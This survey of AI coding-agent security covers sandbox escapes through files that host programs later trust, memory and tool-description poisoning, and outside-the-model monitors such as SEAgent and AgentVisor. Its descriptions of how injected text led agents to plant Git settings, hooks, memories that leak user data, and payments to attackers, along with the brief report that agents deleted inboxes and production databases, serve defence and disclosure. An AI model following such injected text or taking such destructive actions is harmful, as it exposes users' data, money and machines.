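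## The 2026 sandbox escapes through files that host programs later trust

A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can do, but other programs on the developer's computer read the files those commands leave in the project. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) introduced a series of reports by the company Pillar Security on what can go wrong when programs read such files. The series came out on July 20, 2026 and covers seven findings in two code editors, Cursor and Google's Antigravity, and two command-line agents, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

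In most of the seven cases, the agent stayed within its sandbox and wrote a file it had permission to write. A program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded that file with the user's full rights. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* notes that another security firm, Cymulate, had described a similar method earlier in 2026. Auto-GPT's start-up file and Claude Code's missing settings file worked this way too, but those files configured the agent itself. Pillar's series adds files that belong to other programs, such as Git and Python.

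Pillar sells a security product for developers' computers, so it gains if buyers conclude that a sandbox is not enough. But the vendors confirmed most of Pillar's findings and fixed several.

### What the agent runs, what it writes and what the host does next

Cohen and colleagues divide the boundary around an agent into three layers. Direct execution covers the commands the agent can run. Workspace writes are the files it can create or change. Host trust is what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files.

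A sandbox controls only the first two. It does not control the maintainer's editor, which uses the maintainer's rights to look for Python installations in the project, check the state of the Git repository and load any tasks it finds there. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the possible damage includes "everything the agent can write that the host later trusts".

The harm often comes some time after the agent writes the file. In one Cursor finding, the attacker's command ran when the agent finished its turn. In one Antigravity finding, nothing happened until the user restarted the editor and reopened the project. By then the agent was no longer asking to run anything, so the user saw no approval prompt.

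### Four ways the boundary failed

Antigravity's macOS sandbox used a deny-list, so it allowed every operation that its rules did not forbid. Lisichkin (2026), in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*, found that the rules did not cover one way to attach extra storage, and used it to get macOS to start a program outside the sandbox. Apple had patched a related escape in 2023, but the patch didn't protect a sandbox this permissive. Whoever writes a deny-list has to anticipate every service the operating system offers, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder preferred lists of permissions.

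Project settings can also act as code. Cursor accepts hooks in Claude Code's format, and it read them from a file in the project folder. In *The hook was already in the workspace*, Cohen (2026) showed that Cursor's agent could write such a file from inside the sandbox, and that Cursor would then run the hook outside it. The attack worked even if the developer didn't use Claude Code. Cohen blames vendors' tendency to treat compatibility features as harmless, which leads them to protect their own product's settings folder but overlook the one used by the other product. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026), a malicious project could also include the hook already, so the agent didn't have to write it.

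Codex's weak point was a list of commands treated as safe, which it ran outside the sandbox without asking for approval. The list included several Git commands that normally only display information. Fogel (2026) found in *GitPwned* that Codex checked a command's name but not its options, and one of these commands has an option that saves its output to a file. A prompt injection could use that option to change the project's Git settings so that a later, routine Git command would run the attacker's program. Codex's read-only rule for Git's folder did not prevent this, because only the sandbox enforced that rule.

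Reviewers at Bugcrowd, the platform that received Fogel's report, could not reproduce the attack at first because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel answered that a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth. OpenAI agreed that the flaw was serious, with a score of 8.6 out of 10, and fixed it on February 4, 2026, four weeks after the report. The Mend.io vulnerability database entry *WS-2026-0013* (2026) explains that Codex now also inspects a Git command's options and asks for approval unless the command is read-only.

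Cursor had a related flaw, CVE-2026-22708, which Pillar disclosed in January 2026. According to Docker, some commands built into the shell ran without approval even though they were not on the user's list of permitted commands. They could change the conditions under which a later command ran, so a user who approved an ordinary Git command might start the attacker's code.

The remaining failure mode involves privileged background services and doesn't depend on a file that another program picks up later. Docker Desktop, which many developers use to run containers, includes a service with far more rights than a sandboxed agent. *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports nearly the same weakness in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI, whose macOS sandboxes are stricter than Antigravity's and block whatever their rules do not allow. If the user had turned on network access, a command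 in any of these sandboxes could contact the Docker service. The service, a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, would then start a container that could read and change the user's whole home folder. The sandbox didn't block this because it checked only what the agent's own process did.

### How the vendors responded

| Product | What the attack relied on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | A deny-list sandbox | Google lowered the severity; no patch as of July 2026 |
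| Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Docker's background service | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI and Google did not treat it as a vulnerability |
| Cursor | A Python program in the project | Fixed in 3.1.2 (CVE-2026-73217) |
| Cursor | Git data in a folder with an unusual name | Fixed in 3.0.0; CVE pending in July 2026 |
| Codex | A Git command judged safe by name | Fixed in 0.95.0; no CVE |
| Cursor | A hook in Claude Code's format | Fixed in 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
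| Antigravity | A file of automatic tasks | Google lowered the severity; no patch as of July 2026 |

Cohen and colleagues list the Docker finding as fixed, but the advisory they cite is Cursor's. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, then classified it as informational on the grounds that Codex's current permissions block connections to such services unless the user's profile allows them. The Gemini CLI team replied that it had already documented the risk.

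Google accepted both Antigravity findings as valid but considered them hard to exploit, because an attacker would need social engineering or a user who trusts a repository containing a prompt injection. It patched neither, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. The deny-list escape also worked only if the user had changed Antigravity's default settings to turn off Secure Mode and let commands run without approval.

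According to The Next Web, Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned repository is exactly the everyday risk that coding agents introduce. Lisichkin adds that the most exposed users were those who had turned on the sandbox so they could stop worrying. The attack through the task file worked even in Secure Mode and required only that the user restart the editor.

Google's argument is stronger when the attacker controls the whole project. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of coding agents, calls this a relatively strong adversary because a malicious project can do harm through its own code and settings with no agent involved. The argument is weaker for the bug-fixing assistant, because the maintainer has good reason to trust the project and the attacker's text arrives in a bug report.

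### Why a fixed list of files falls short

Antigravity's editing tools already refused to change Git's data and several of the editor's settings files, but Lisichkin (2026) found in *A time bomb in .vscode* that the list of protected files omitted the file of automatic tasks. The obvious repair is to add that file to the list, which would stop this particular attack. Two of the Cursor findings are harder to address, because the developers could have known exactly what kind of file was dangerous and still failed to protect it by name.

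One escape used the virtual environment that many Python projects have, a folder with its own Python program and packages. Cursor came with a Microsoft extension that searched the project for these folders and ran the Python program in each one to learn its version. The agent inside the sandbox could replace that program, and the extension would then run the replacement outside the sandbox. In *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, Lisichkin (2026) explains that blocking the usual folder names would not have prevented this, because the extension recognised a virtual environment by its files, whatever the folder was called. It even ran programs from test folders named as if they held cached data or build output. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026), published three weeks after Pillar's series, gives the flaw a severity score of 7.7.

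The other concerns Git. Cursor's sandbox blocked changes to Git's settings file in its usual place, but Git can store a repository's data in a folder with any name. In *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, Cohen (2026) had the agent create a repository whose folder had a different name. Cursor's Git extension detected the new repository and, while checking its state, ran a program named in its settings. Cohen attributes the flaw to Cursor protecting a filename instead of what the filename represented.

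Whether a file is dangerous depends on which programs read it and how they recognise it. That changes whenever the developer installs an extension, updates an editor or tries a second agent, and the author of the sandbox rules may never learn of the change.

A more basic difficulty is that no list can protect every file that some program will execute and still leave the agent anything to do. The bug-fixing assistant's job is to edit source code and tests, and the maintainer will run both. The maintainer can at least read changes to source code and decide when to run it, whereas an extension may run a Python program it finds in a folder without anyone deciding to. Write protection still suits the agent's own permission settings, but it isn't enough on its own.

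### What the alternatives cost

One option is to deny all of the agent's operations by default, including writes. This would have blocked Antigravity's task file even if nobody had anticipated it. Lisichkin warns that the people who write the rules may spend a week tracing mysterious hangs to a system service they forgot to allow, and that a list of permitted writes breaks real work at first and takes more effort to maintain. The maintainer would be interrupted whenever a fix needs a file in a new place. Denying by default also did not stop the Docker attack. Lisichkin thinks a list of permitted writes is better than a deny-list but still addresses the wrong problem, because it controls what the agent writes and not what other programs do with it.

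Another option, which Cohen proposes for hooks, is to run the helper programs under the agent's own policy. If a hook could do only what the agent could do directly, an attacker would gain nothing by planting one. But developers' hooks that legitimately need more access, for example to update a file outside the project, would fail or stop to ask permission. Cohen's milder proposal is a dedicated approval that names the command and the file it came from, but an agent could rewrite a hook's script after the user had approved it. NVIDIA warns in its guidance on sandboxing agents that approving something once and letting it run many times "is not an adequate control".

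An editor can also automate fewer tasks. If it doesn't search for virtual environments automatically, a developer may have to select the right Python interpreter by hand. Cohen also suggests turning off the Git setting involved in the Cursor attack while the editor examines a new repository. Large projects may then feel slower, because the setting lets Git get a list of changed files from a helper program instead of scanning them all.

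That Git setting has also affected agents other than Cursor. According to the software company grith, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published eight ways to use it to run code through coding agents on September 1, 2026. They covered seven agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and four of the eight still worked at the time. In grith's test, the hostile setting came with the project. A widely cited Git safeguard from 2022 didn't stop it, but clearing the setting did, and grith says Claude Code clears it every time it calls Git.

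Restricting helpers is difficult because nobody controls all of them. Cursor's developers can change how Cursor runs hooks, but Microsoft writes the Python extension, and the maintainer may open the same project in another editor or an ordinary terminal.

Tracking who wrote a file would let each program decide whether to trust it. macOS already does a little of this by tagging files that a sandboxed program creates, and the service that opens applications refuses to launch anything with the tag. This blocked the simplest way out of Antigravity's sandbox, but the escape that worked used storage that can't hold such tags. Cohen and colleagues want developer tools to also distinguish between files from the user, the repository and the agent. For instance, Cursor's Git extension could ignore a repository that the agent created until the user confirmed it.

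This is close to Biba's "no read down" rule, which keeps trusted programs from taking in less trusted data, and it is inconvenient for the same reason. When an agent writes most of a project, most of the files carry its tag, and a developer who has to confirm each one will probably stop reading them first. It's also unclear whether a file still counts as the agent's after a person edits it. Git doesn't store these tags, so they would disappear when a colleague downloaded the project.

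Pillar's own product records what the agent wrote, which program outside the sandbox read it and whether that program then ran something. Such a record would help a company notice and trace an escape, which is useful when nobody can list every dangerous file in advance. But recording an execution doesn't prevent it, and Cohen and colleagues don't report how many escapes the product catches or how often it raises a false alarm.

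### How common these flaws are

Seven findings from one company are weak evidence about coding agents in general, but two broader surveys found similar problems. Lee and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, examined eight widely used coding agents in 2025. They intercepted the messages between each agent and its model, read the source code where it was public and reverse-engineered much of the rest. They found 15 security issues and combined them into complete attacks. With default settings and no user approval, five of the eight agents ran the attacker's commands, and four of those five also let the attacker take data from anywhere on the computer.

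The study does not name the agents, because the researchers were still disclosing the flaws to the vendors. All eight agents kept their rule files, which hold standing instructions for the model, in the project folder, and seven passed those instructions to the model without notifying the user.

Nil Ashkenazi and Philip Tsukerman of Palo Alto Networks collected far more cases. In *Bad Vibes*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia 2026 security conference, they said they had sent vendors at least 81 reports before they stopped counting. They listed 26 reports of commands that got past approval rules, 43 of flaws in how agents restrict access to files, and 13 of sandbox escapes. The sandbox escapes affected Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The two looked for flaws wherever they could find them, so the totals can't be used to rank the products, but they found every type of flaw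 in many agents.

Only 18 of the reports had led to CVEs, some of them not yet public. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Cursor paid Ashkenazi and Tsukerman about $50,000 in all. The two found that most large vendors fixed bugs quickly but were slow to assign CVE numbers, and that not every vendor considered prompt injection attacks severe. A short list of CVEs is therefore poor evidence that an agent is safe. The Codex flaw in Pillar's series also suggests this, since it scored 8.6 but never received a CVE number.

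They advise running coding agents in a container or virtual machine. That keeps the agent's commands away from the rest of the computer, but if the project folder is shared with the host, the maintainer's editor and Git will still read whatever the agent leaves there. To contain those programs too, the maintainer would have to run the editor's extensions, Git and the project's tests inside the same container or virtual machine.

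## Agent memory and tool descriptions

An agent can carry a stranger's text from one session to the next in its own notes, even if the maintainer runs every tool in one container. These notes are a trusted component, and the model reads them near the maintainer's standing instructions, sometimes in the same block of text.

An injection in a bug report works only while the report is in the context. If an attacker gets the same text into memory once, the text can affect sessions unrelated to the report.

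### How untrusted text enters memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe an agent's memory as a store *S*, a write function *W* that turns the current context into a change to the store, and a retrieval function *R* that selects entries for a given query. They found four ways for the agent to write an entry:

- Some text in the context tells the agent to remember something, and the agent saves it as given.
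- The developer's instructions tell the model to save whatever seems relevant, and the model decides what qualifies.
- The context grows too long or the session ends, and the model condenses it into a summary that the harness keeps. This is called compaction.
- The agent turns a task it has finished into a skill, a set of steps to reuse on similar tasks.

A stranger's text can enter through any of these. In the last three, it doesn't need to contain an instruction, because the model may save a false statement that looks like a useful fact about the project. Dash and colleagues found that agents typically store whatever the model decides to save without checking it, and can't reliably track where an entry came from.

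Some agents load their memory at the start of every session, and others search it only when the model issues a query. Skills carry the most risk, since the agent follows them step by step. An agent that refines its own skills may also treat each error-free run as evidence that every step belongs there, including any step an attacker added.

### ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in April 2024. The model could call a tool to save a fact about the user, and ChatGPT included the saved facts in later conversations. In May, Johann Rehberger reported that a website could make ChatGPT save false information about the user. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern.

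Rehberger then combined the false memories with an older flaw. ChatGPT could display images from outside servers, and a request for an image can carry the user's data in its address. OpenAI had added a check to the web version in December 2023, but the later macOS app lacked it. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, from September 2024, shows that after a user of the app opened a hostile page or document, ChatGPT stored a memory that made it send the attacker everything the user typed, and its own replies, in all later conversations. Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024) adds that a planted memory could make ChatGPT keep fetching new instructions from the attacker's server.

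OpenAI fixed the macOS app that September, in version 1.2024.247, by closing the leak through images, but untrusted pages could still write memories. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* found that they still could in May 2025. It also found the saved memories in the system prompt, the part of the context that holds the developer's instructions. Tenable's 2025 advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, describes a way to plant memories through the comment sections of ordinary blogs and news sites. ChatGPT browsed with a second model that had no access to the user's memories, but this did not prevent the attack, and the advisory listed the flaw as unpatched.

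OpenAI changed how ChatGPT writes memories. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, says the original feature saved facts during a conversation and needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember something. ChatGPT now also builds its memory in the background from many past conversations. *Memory in ChatGPT*, also from OpenAI, says the sources can include the user's files and connected apps such as Gmail.

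This makes a planted memory harder to find. In 2024, Rehberger advised users to review their saved memories and delete suspicious ones. Users can now read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary may leave details out, and the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. Anyone can send an email to a Gmail account, so a stranger's message could in principle contribute to a memory even if the user never discussed it with ChatGPT. A temporary chat doesn't add to the memory, but the user has to remember to start one.

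### How often poisoning works

*MemHarmBench* (2026) separates three events that a single success rate would combine: the agent reads a hostile instruction, keeps it in memory, and later follows it when making a decision. Dash and colleagues measured the second and third. They ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B. Each case combined an ordinary task, such as handling files or email, with outside material containing the attacker's instruction. Another language model then checked whether the instruction, or a paraphrase of it, was in memory. The researchers also made a related request in a new session to test whether the agent followed the instruction.

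| What the attacker's text contains | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: followed later | Hermes: stored | Hermes: followed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| A request that depends on a common reply from the user | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| A repeated claim that a summary is likely to keep | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A false fact that looks relevant | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
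| A false record of an earlier success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| A task that the agent turns into a skill | No such feature | No such feature | 58.3% | 61.7% |

The "followed later" rates count only the cases in which the agent had stored the instruction. Multiplying the two rates in each row and averaging the results gives an attack's chance of succeeding from start to finish, about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

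Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' designs. Hermes saves memories more readily, summarises sooner and puts its whole memory into the system prompt when a session starts, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool. The features that help Hermes on long projects also make it easier to poison. The exact rates may not apply to other models. For email, Slack and web pages, the researchers also put the attacker's text in a block labelled as untrusted, which may have made the model more careful than in ordinary use.

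Dash and colleagues tested four filters for prompt injection, which helped only partly. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as an explicit request to remember something, but 43% of those that read like ordinary facts or records. Retraining or adapting three of the filters for memory attacks did not change the overall results much. The researchers therefore recommend checking what the agent is about to store and recording its source, instead of relying on a filter for incoming text.

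*Bad Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems with four models and found that a model could refuse a hostile instruction but leave it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model might follow it. Some agents removed the instruction or added a security rule, while others moved the instruction to a more trusted location.

Companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites whose prompts also tell the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. It counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These are attempts, so the figures don't show how many assistants complied.

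### Permissions derived from a summary

A summary can also affect what an agent is allowed to do within a single session. Some defences derive permissions from the user's request. In Progent, for example, a language model turns the request into a list of permitted tools and arguments before the agent acts, and a separate program enforces the list. Such defences rely on the text in the position of the latest user message having come from the user.

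Fei, Fei and colleagues found in November 2026 that compaction breaks that assumption (*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*). They recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the harness inserted the model's summary as a user message. Any text from a stranger that survived in the summary was then in the place where a defence like Progent reads the user's request.

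In one experiment, a user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number as plain information. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%) when one model wrote the permissions, and in 59% when a stronger model did. Permissions derived from the user's own messages never allowed that payment. When the researchers let an agent act on permissions derived from the summary, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

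Progent's own integrations set permissions once per session, so a summary can't change them. Fei and colleagues instead derived new permissions for each request, because this let the agent finish a second task in 41 of 60 sessions, compared with only 7 of 60 under fixed permissions. The weakness is therefore in this more useful version of Progent, not the one its developers supplied.

A better summariser would solve only part of the problem. Recent models flagged injected instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account number, but they rarely flagged an account number presented as plain data. Fei and colleagues prove a limit that explains the difference. Let *p* be the probability that a system accepts a value from a genuine record, and *q* the probability that it accepts one from a forgery. If the system sees only text, with nothing reliable to show who wrote it,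 then

*p* − *q* ≤ *d*

where *d* is the total variation distance between what the system reads in the two cases. This is the largest gap in probability that any yes-or-no test on the text could produce. The system's decision is itself such a test, so it can't do better. If the attacker copies the format and typical values of genuine records exactly, *d* is zero and the system accepts forgeries as often as real ones. An instruction addressed to the model is easier to spot because genuine notices from landlords don't contain any.

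Their fix gives the agent and the permission system different inputs. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and carries the messages unchanged through compaction. The agent reads the summary, but the permission system receives only the tagged messages, complete and in order. If a check fails, the permission system receives nothing and permits no actions. In 40 attacked sessions, 7 attacks succeeded without this fix. None succeeded with it as long as the agent worked from the summary, and the agent completed no fewer of the user's tasks.

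OpenAI has made a simpler change. Since October 15, 2026, the model that reviews actions in Codex has treated summaries as the assistant's words. Fei and colleagues built a filter on the same principle, and it matched their gate while all the messages stayed inside one process. But when the harness reloaded messages from a file that the agent could write to, the filter accepted copied user messages that the gate rejected. The gate requires that the agent be unable to read the keys as well as change them, because an agent that knew a key could produce valid tags.

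The gate also can't decide whether to trust a value that the user tells the agent to take from a document. If the user asks the agent to pay whichever account a notice lists, someone has to authenticate the notice.

### Binding a memory to its origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) applies a similar idea to memories that last across sessions. When the agent writes an entry, a monitor outside the model labels it by the channel the text came through. Entries from the user or a trusted tool may drive consequential actions, such as payments, changes to settings or sending data. The agent's own notes may only inform its answers, and entries from untrusted sources may not drive any such action.

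Labels alone are easy to lose. The agent may rewrite a web page as its own note, a trusted tool may return text that a stranger supplied, or an attacker may plant the same claim in several places so that it looks confirmed. Louck calls this laundering. To prevent it, the monitor labels anything derived from untrusted text as untrusted, however harmless the new wording looks. This resembles Biba's low-water mark policy, except that the new entry's integrity level falls, not the program's.

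For example, an agent might save a note from an email giving a supplier's new bank account number. When the agent later tries to pay that account, the monitor detects that the number came from an untrusted source and blocks the payment. The payment can go ahead only if two independent trusted sources, such as the company's supplier register and the bank, confirm the number, or if the user approves that particular payment. The user's approval becomes invalid if the account or amount changes.

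In tests with eight models, laundered memories led an undefended agent to take the attacker's action 68% of the time. A defence that checked the content of memories did not lower this rate, and one that tracked how each entry was derived reduced it to 47%. Louck's monitor stopped every attack and allowed all the legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed. However, Louck wrote the stand-ins for the rival defences and built the test around the kinds of laundering the monitor is designed to stop. The monitor also blocked all 1,152 attempts using four attacks published by other researchers. This is better evidence, though Louck adapted those attacks to the same test program.

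The machine-checked guarantee covers a small model of the system with three memory entries, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirming sources. A program called TLC explored all 3,270 states this model can reach and found none in which an untrusted entry caused a consequential action without confirmation or the user's approval. TLC also checked that no single step can take the model from a safe state to an unsafe one. Louck argues by hand that the same reasoning holds for any number of entries and sessions, but a computer has not checked that extension.

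The proof assumes that the labels are correct, that the confirming sources are independent and that no attacker controls the channel through which the user approves actions. If an attacker controls a trusted tool, the monitor will label its output as trusted. Microsoft's buttons raise a similar problem. Their text reaches the assistant as a prompt from the user, so a monitor that labels text by channel would presumably label it as the user's. The guarantee also does not cover biased answers. A planted memory that makes an assistant recommend one company's products would not trigger the monitor unless the assistant then tried to buy something.

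The design works best when the risk lies in one identifiable value, such as an account number. It is harder to apply to the bug-fixing assistant, because the stranger's report can influence every line of the fix and there is no register to check the new code against.

### Tool descriptions

An agent also reads stored text that neither it nor its user wrote. Outside servers supply tool descriptions through the Model Context Protocol, and the model uses them to decide which tool to call and how. Each description is therefore in effect an instruction from whoever runs the server.

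In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that a tool's description could contain hidden instructions. The user saw a simple tool, such as one that added numbers, while the model read a longer description with instructions to pass private files to the tool. A hostile description could also change how the model used another server's tools, so the attack could work even if the model never called the hostile tool. Isolating the code behind each tool does not prevent this, because the model reads all the descriptions in the same context.

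Invariant Labs also warned that a server could offer a harmless description, wait for the user to approve it, and then replace it. Cursor had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-54136, in the settings for its tool servers. Cursor asked the user to approve a server listed in a shared project, but did not ask again when somebody changed the entry. A collaborator who could edit the project could replace the approved command with another, which Cursor then ran on the user's computer. The flaw affected versions up to 1.2.4, and version 1.3 asks for approval again after any change. In a separate Cursor flaw, CVE-2025-54135, the agent added a server itself, and no earlier approval was involved.

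Pinning prevents a tool's description and settings from changing unnoticed. When the user approves a tool, the harness stores a hash of both and requests approval again if a later version produces a different hash. With signing, the publisher attaches a cryptographic signature to the description, so the harness can verify who issued it and whether anyone altered it in transit. The publisher can still sign a hostile update, but pinning would flag the change.

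Neither method helps if the description was hostile when the user approved it. The hash will match on every later check, and a valid signature shows only who wrote the text. The user or a reviewer still has to read the full description before the first approval, including any part that the program's interface normally hides. Even then, a remote server can change what a tool does without changing its description.

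In *ACE*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, Li, Mallick and colleagues tested whether isolation could make up for untrustworthy descriptions. They attacked IsolateGPT, which runs each app in its own sandbox and passes all communication through a central hub. A model in the hub reads the descriptions of the installed apps and chooses which ones the system may use for a task. They manipulated that choice with a malicious description, without breaking out of any sandbox. Two further attacks used an app's output to disrupt or take over the model that runs the plan.

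The proposed alternative, ACE, makes the plan before any app's text can influence it. A model sees only the user's request and writes an abstract plan, such as "read this file, then email its contents to this address". ACE then matches each step to an installed app, checks the resulting plan against rules about where data may go, and runs it without letting the apps' output change it. ACE stopped all the new attacks and all those in two standard benchmarks, and it scored above 80% on a test of ordinary tool use.

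A hostile description might still get its app chosen for a step, but it can't add steps to the plan. The drawback is that the agent can't revise the plan after reading something unexpected. That is acceptable for emailing a file, but the bug-fixing assistant usually has to read the report before it can tell which files to open.

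## SEAgent and AgentVisor, which check tool calls outside the model

ACE fixes its plan before the agent reads untrusted text. An agent that chooses its next step from what it reads needs a check on each step. Write protection can't provide that check when the agent works through email, a bank or a company database, because the harm happens on someone else's server. An agent with access to a mailbox can delete every message in it without changing a file on the user's computer, and a sandbox that allows connections to the mail service can't distinguish deleting from reading. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Sapien* that agents have already emptied users' inboxes and deleted production databases.

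The difference does show in the tool call, which names a function and its arguments. Several designs therefore put a separate program between the model and its tools to decide whether to allow each call.

### What the checker needs

Security engineers call such a program a reference monitor. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes one named ARM and explains how it meets the three classical requirements:

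- Every call passes through the monitor (complete mediation). ARM is the only connection between the model and the server that runs its tools.
- The model cannot change the monitor. ARM runs in a separate process, and the agent cannot edit its rules or its record of where data came from.
- People can inspect the monitor. ARM's rules always give the same answer for the same input, so engineers can test each layer separately.

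*Agenra* (2026) adds that the agent must not be able to issue approvals, and that the code that passes calls to the tools needs the same protection as the monitor. Agenra's core functions have proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but the monitor can still enforce only the rules that someone has written.

### SEAgent's labels

SEAgent, described in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026), checks tool calls using fixed rules. The paper defines privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set of tool calls and messages between agents that fulfils a request. Nobody knows this set in advance, so SEAgent looks for suspicious flows of information instead.

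Before the agents start work, developers label each tool with five attributes. Two of the researchers' examples are a tool that reads a note and one that turns on a camera:

| Attribute | Possible values | Read a note | Turn on a camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object: what the tool acts on | Local, external, physical | External | Physical |
| Action | Read, write, execute | Read | Execute |
| Sensitivity: how much harm it could do | Low, moderate, high | Low | High |
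| Integrity: whether its output may contain hostile text | Trusted, unfiltered | Unfiltered | Trusted |
| Privacy: whether its output may contain personal data | General, personal | General | General |

In SEAgent, each agent has an integrity label, and each document database has labels for integrity and privacy. While the system runs, SEAgent builds a graph whose nodes are the user, the agents, the databases and the individual tool calls. Each arrow records information passing from one node to another. A policy specifies a path through the graph, a condition on the labels along it, and whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user.

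Suppose a homeowner installs a web search agent from an outside developer, who has hidden an instruction in it to have the front door unlocked. The home also has a trusted agent that controls the locks. SEAgent handles the attack like this:

1. The search agent comes from an unverified source, so its integrity label is unfiltered. The tool that unlocks the door has high sensitivity.
2. The homeowner asks for a web search, and SEAgent draws an arrow from the user to the search agent.
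3. The search agent asks the lock agent to open the door. SEAgent adds an arrow between the two agents.
4. The lock agent requests the unlocking tool, and SEAgent adds that call to the graph before running it.
5. One policy denies any path from an unfiltered agent to a tool whose sensitivity isn't low, whatever lies between them. The path matches, so SEAgent blocks the call and warns the homeowner.

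A check on only the last caller would have allowed the call, because the lock agent is trusted and is permitted to open the door. The lock agent is a confused deputy, and the graph shows on whose behalf it is acting.

### How well SEAgent works

With four policies of this kind, SEAgent blocked every attack in two standard benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. In AgentDojo, 39% of attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded. Ji and colleagues had no large benchmark for attacks between agents and relied on case studies such as the one with the door.

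These results assume correct labels. The researchers had a language model propose labels and then corrected them by hand. The model and the human annotators agreed at 0.95 overall but only 0.77 on sensitivity, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, the model rated a tool for opening web pages as low sensitivity, an error that could let an attack through. People rated the tool moderate because it could lead a user to a phishing site.

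In a set of everyday tasks that the researchers had condensed into single requests, SEAgent raised no false alarms in tasks with one or two tools and two (5.1%) in tasks with three or more. In both cases, the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The suggested remedy is to label Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so this would also give attackers a way in.

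SEAgent's policy checks took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average, and most of the overhead comes from its memory. SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' context after each request, and a model then picks the earlier entries that the next request needs. The model returns only the entries' numbers, and SEAgent restores the original text and its source, so outside text can't be turned into a summary that appears to come from the user. This process raised the average time for a one-tool task in short conversations from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds, but it cut the text that models processed in longer tasks with several agents by about a third. The longer tests ran without labels or enforced policies, so they don't measure false alarms.

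Two of SEAgent's design choices favour convenience over safety. If no policy matches, it allows the call, the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. When a policy requires the user's decision, the user can choose to always allow that pattern, which creates a permanent exception. Users tired of approval prompts might create many such exceptions.

### AgentVisor's untrusted guest

AgentVisor, from April 2026, borrows its structure from virtual machines, where a program called a hypervisor controls what each guest system can do to the hardware. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, treat the agent as the guest. It reads everything and proposes tool calls, and a second component, the visor, puts each proposal through three checks:

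- *Suitability* asks whether an assistant with this role should use the tool at all.
- *Taint* asks whether the call serves the user's goal or introduces a new one.
- *Integrity* asks whether the arguments, such as the recipient of an email, match what the user specified or the task has established.

If a check fails, the visor returns a structured explanation and the agent gets one chance to revise the call.

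Ordinary code fixes the order of the checks, the information the visor receives and the single retry, but a language model makes all three judgements. The taint check is the model's opinion of whether a call fits the request, unlike SEAgent's tracking of labels. Engineers can't inspect that opinion as they can a rule, and a prompt injection could influence it.

For that reason, the visor never receives the web pages or emails that the agent reads. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a list of earlier calls with a short summary of each result. Hostile text can still influence the visor indirectly, because the agent may have written the call's arguments after reading it, and a summary may repeat part of it. The separation gives no protection when the attacker is the user, because the visor has to receive the user's request.

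The visor still did well in tests, with Ying and colleagues reporting an overall attack success rate of 0.65%. With GPT-4o as the agent, none of the attacks from malicious users succeeded, compared with 83 to 97% without a defence. The success rate of the strongest attack hidden in outside content fell from 45% to 0.7%. Without any attack, the agent completed 91.4% of tasks in one benchmark, down from 94.3%, and an unchanged 85% in the other. Ordinary tasks took about 1.4 times as long.

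The retry accounts for much of this usefulness. When the visor only blocked bad calls, the agent completed none of its original tasks under direct attack, compared with 86% when it could try again. But AgentVisor runs the revised call without checking it, so it lacks complete mediation just after it detects a problem. The risk is reduced because the agent writes the revision from the user's request, the cleaned history and the visor's objection, without seeing the raw outside text. Allowing two or three rounds of correction did not change the attack success rate.

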